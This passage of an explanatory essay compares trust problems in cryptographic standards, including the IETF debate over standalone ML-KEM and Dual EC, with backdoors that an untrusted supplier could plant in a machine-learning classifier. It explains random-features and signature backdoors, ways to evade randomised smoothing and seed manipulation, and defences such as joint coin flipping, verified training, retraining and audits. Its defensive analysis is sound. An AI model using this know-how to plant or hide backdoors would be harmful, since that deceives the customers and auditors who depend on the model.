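Supporters of publication reply that the IETF is not endorsing standalone ML-KEM. Dukhovni (2026) points out in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the document is informational and that the IETF's registry will not mark the method as recommended. Publication would give people who have chosen it a stable description of how to use it. Software already supports the method, and two other standards bodies, O-RAN and IEEE 802.11, asked the IETF to publish. Another participant, Nico Williams, wrote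 that "Not trusting the NSA and friends is not a technical argument".

Williams is right that distrust of the NSA is not evidence of a flaw in ML-KEM, which NIST chose through an open international selection. Dual EC is better evidence for Lange's point, since it reached many users who had never read the standard. The case for hybrids also doesn't require accusing the NSA of bad faith, since honest designers can overlook a weakness.

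The IETF's working group asked for objections three times. The first round ended in December 2025 without a consensus to publish. In July 2026 the chairs declared a rough consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to release any further analysis. The IESG (2026), the IETF's steering group, then invited final comments until 13 August. Ivezic thinks the decision to go ahead was defensible but that the chairs should have explained their count to the public.

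The latest draft cites Checkoway and colleagues' study of Dual EC in TLS. The editors added the citation after Jacob Appelbaum objected that ML-KEM shows the recipient raw output from the sender's random number generator. The sender picks 32 random bytes and encrypts them for the recipient, who then decrypts them. Shumow and Ferguson needed that much output to recover the state of Dual EC. An earlier version of the algorithm hashed the bytes first. NIST dropped that step because the standard already requires an approved generator, but Dual EC was once approved too. Dukhovni dismissed the objection as scaremongering, arguing that anyone with a poor generator should replace it or process its output. A hybrid would not solve the problem either, because the sender's elliptic-curve secret normally comes from the same generator.

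On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results it found using an unreleased Claude model. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one paper describes a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier methods on some of the problems behind ML-KEM, but only at sizes far larger than those in use. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-KEM uses. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), independent cryptographers agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM. They encouraged hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations.

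The new attack strengthens the case for combining methods that rely on different problems more than the case for today's hybrids. A quantum computer large enough to run it could also break elliptic curves, so the elliptic-curve half of the hybrid would not help. Protection against a future quantum attack on ML-KEM would require a second post-quantum method based on a different problem. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST to standardise more such methods, even if they are less efficient.

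The NSA recently pointed operators of national security systems and defence contractors to the IETF's hybrid methods, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. This does not fit the suspicion that the agency wants to get rid of hybrids. The NSA's list of approved algorithms requires ML-KEM at the highest security level, which one of the three hybrids includes.

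### Who picks the random numbers?

A company that trains a model can publish its code, its data and the reasons for its overall design, but it cannot give a reason for each weight, because the weights are set by training. Buyers therefore have to ask how the company ran the training, starting with the random numbers it used.

The bank can prevent the random-features backdoor, which depends on rigged random vectors, by supplying the vectors itself. If other customers do not trust the bank, all of them can generate the numbers together, using a method that cryptographers call coin flipping:

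1. Each party picks a random string and publishes a hash of it.
2. Once all the hashes are public, each party reveals its string, and the others check it against the hash.
3. They XOR the strings to get the final result.

If the bank has 1011, a regulator has 0110 and Snoogle has 1100, the result is 0001. Real strings would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from their hashes. The result is unpredictable as long as one party picked its string at random and kept it secret until step 2. Snoogle could still wait for the others to reveal their strings and then refuse to reveal its own if it disliked the result. The others must treat a refusal as cheating, because starting again would give Snoogle another try.

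A public generator can expand the result into as many numbers as training needs, so this adds little work. Snoogle should commit to its data, code and settings before anyone reveals a string. Otherwise it could try many combinations and keep the one that suits it best, as the imaginary saboteur Jerry did with elliptic curves.

The bank also has to know that Snoogle used these numbers. With random features, it can check the vectors directly, because training leaves them unchanged in the finished model. But most training methods gradually overwrite the random starting values, so the bank would need other evidence.

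### Proof of honest training

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using verified computation, in which the trainer proves to the customer that it ran an agreed program correctly. Checking the proof takes much less work than running the program, and a false proof will almost certainly fail the check.

If D is the data and r the random numbers, the trainer proves that the delivered model is

h = Train(D; r).

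A proof that the delivered model equals Train(D; r) would stop Snoogle from adding a signature check after training, because the altered model would no longer satisfy the equation. The random-features backdoor would still get through, because Snoogle runs Train correctly in that attack and the proof does not cover how Snoogle chose r. The customer therefore has to supply r, help generate it, or get a separate proof that the trainer sampled it honestly.

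Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that better technology will reduce this work, but they consider another limit more serious. The method works when the customer knows which program to run and only needs someone else's computers. Many customers also pay for the supplier's expertise, so the supplier decides how to train the model. A proof that the supplier ran its own program correctly does not rule out a backdoor planted by that program. The proof also does not show that the training data is free of tampering, so a model trained on poisoned examples could still have a valid proof.

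### Training the model again

Someone with the same code, data and random numbers could repeat the training and compare the result with the supplier's model. If this were done once in public, every customer could use the result, much as programmers can rebuild software from its published source to check the version that people download. Such a comparison would have exposed the tampering in the XZ Utils release, whose packages contained a script missing from the public source.

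Repeating the training costs as much as the original, and a bank that could afford it might not need Snoogle. Getting exactly the same weights is also difficult. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When many processors share the work, the order can vary between runs, and long training can magnify the differences. If the buyer accepts small mismatches, a signal could be hidden in them. Requiring an exact match may mean using slower methods.

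Even an exact match does not show that Snoogle chose the original vectors at random. If it picked them to fit its key, anyone who repeats the training with them will reproduce the backdoor.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

Since inspection can fail, the bank might try to disable any backdoor without first looking for one. It could train the delivered model a little more on its own data, hoping to disrupt the hidden mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a signature backdoor can survive this, but they left open whether the random-features backdoor can be made to survive as well.

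Another defence, randomised smoothing, changes the inputs instead of the model. The bank makes many copies of each application, adds random noise to every copy and takes the model's most common answer. Suppose the noise changes the requested amount by up to $100 in either direction, so that a request for $5,000 becomes a random amount between $4,900 and $5,100. If Snoogle's trigger adds $10, the range becomes $4,910 to $5,110, which overlaps with 95 per cent of the original range. The share of copies that the model approves can therefore change by at most five percentage points. If the model refuses 80 per cent of copies of the honest application, it must refuse at least 75 per cent of copies of the altered one, whatever its weights contain.

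The bank has to run the model many times for each decision, and the noise can make its answers less accurate. The protection also weakens quickly when a trigger changes many numbers at once. If the trigger shifts 100 numbers by the same proportion as in the example, the overlap falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The bank would need much more noise to compensate.

The bank must also know roughly how large the trigger is. If Snoogle knows that the noise never exceeds $100, it can design a trigger that adds $500, so the two ranges no longer overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer might plant a backdoor that only a great deal of noise can disable, and that much noise would also make the model useless for honest applications.

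*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that can provably weaken or remove some backdoors. The defences draw on random self-reducibility, an older idea that lets a user work out the answer to one question from the answers to random questions.

Suppose the correct answer for any number x is 3x modulo 17. A supplier's program follows this rule except when x is 5, where it gives 0 instead of 15. A user who wants the answer for 5 can pick a random number, such as 9, and ask for the answers for 9 and for 14, which is 5 + 9. The program returns 10 and 8, and 8 − 10 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. The method fails for two of the 17 possible random numbers, 0 and 5, so the user can repeat it and take the most common result. She doesn't need to know the multiplier 3, only that the correct answer is a fixed multiple of x modulo 17.

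The defence needs only black-box access, so it works even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. It requires extra queries and relies on a mathematical pattern in the correct answers. The supplier cannot remove that pattern by tampering with the model, but many real tasks may not have one. For example, nobody has shown that sound loan decisions follow a rule that would let a bank reconstruct one applicant's result from the results of random applicants.

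The bank could also copy the idea behind hybrids by buying models from two suppliers and approving a loan only if both approve it. Snoogle's backdoor could then no longer get a loan approved by itself, though it could still cause a refusal. If each model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will refuse almost 10 per cent. The protection is also weaker than in cryptography, because an altered application might get past both models. Eggen and colleagues found that some of their triggers also worked on models without the backdoor.

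### What an auditor needs to see

Most buyers cannot run these checks themselves and would have to rely on an outside auditor. An auditor who receives only the finished model faces the same limits as anyone else with white-box access.

Training records give an auditor more to work with. They might include earlier versions of the code, the sources of the data and messages between engineers. People learned more about where Dual EC's points came from through such records than through mathematics. A list of the random numbers used in training would not be enough, because tampered numbers look normal. The auditor also needs to know how the company generated the numbers, and a dishonest company could invent that part of the record.

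An evaluator can do much more if she arrives before training starts, because she can contribute to the random numbers, record hashes of the code and data, and later check that the company used those numbers, code and data. For this purpose, evaluators inside a laboratory are most useful if they have access to the training as well as the resulting model. They should also record a hash of the final weights, so that customers can check that they received the model the evaluators examined. Customers who use a model only through an online service cannot make that comparison and have to trust whoever runs it.

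Legal powers can help an auditor get records that a company would rather keep private. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, including how their providers trained them. The Commission can also evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can therefore examine more than the finished model, but if it starts investigating after training, it cannot replace the random numbers the provider has already used.

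An audit can also fail because the auditor checks the wrong thing, as a laboratory did when it certified Juniper's firewall software. Any agreement to admit an auditor, voluntary or compulsory, should therefore state which records she can see, when she can start and whether she can publish her findings.

### The cost of distrust

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume that it might contain a backdoor. This follows from their proofs, but the proofs do not establish how likely a backdoor is or how much a buyer should spend on preventing one. Nobody has found a cryptographic backdoor of this kind in a model in use. A small business that demanded a proof of honest training for every model it bought would pay a great deal to avoid a rare danger, and might do better to spend the money on ordinary security.

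Refusing a suspect product can also leave a user with something worse. A user who rejected DES because of its unexplained tables could have ended up with a cipher that lacked DES's protection against differential cryptanalysis. Anyone who puts off adopting ML-KEM because of the new lattice attack runs the same risk today. Breaking existing systems would take far less quantum computing power than breaking ML-KEM, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group advised against delay.

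According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. The same precaution makes sense for models. A bank that can switch models within a day does not have to decide in advance whether its supplier is honest, and can limit the damage if it later becomes suspicious.

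How much a buyer should demand depends on what is at stake and whether the supplier has a reason to cheat. The NSA was an eavesdropping agency supplying a component of encryption, so NIST had good grounds to ask for more than a promise. Some demands are also easy for an honest supplier to meet. The NSA could have derived Q from a public phrase with almost no effort, and many companies could let a customer contribute to a random seed about as easily. A supplier that refuses such a request may have an innocent reason, but the buyer should ask for that reason before signing the contract.
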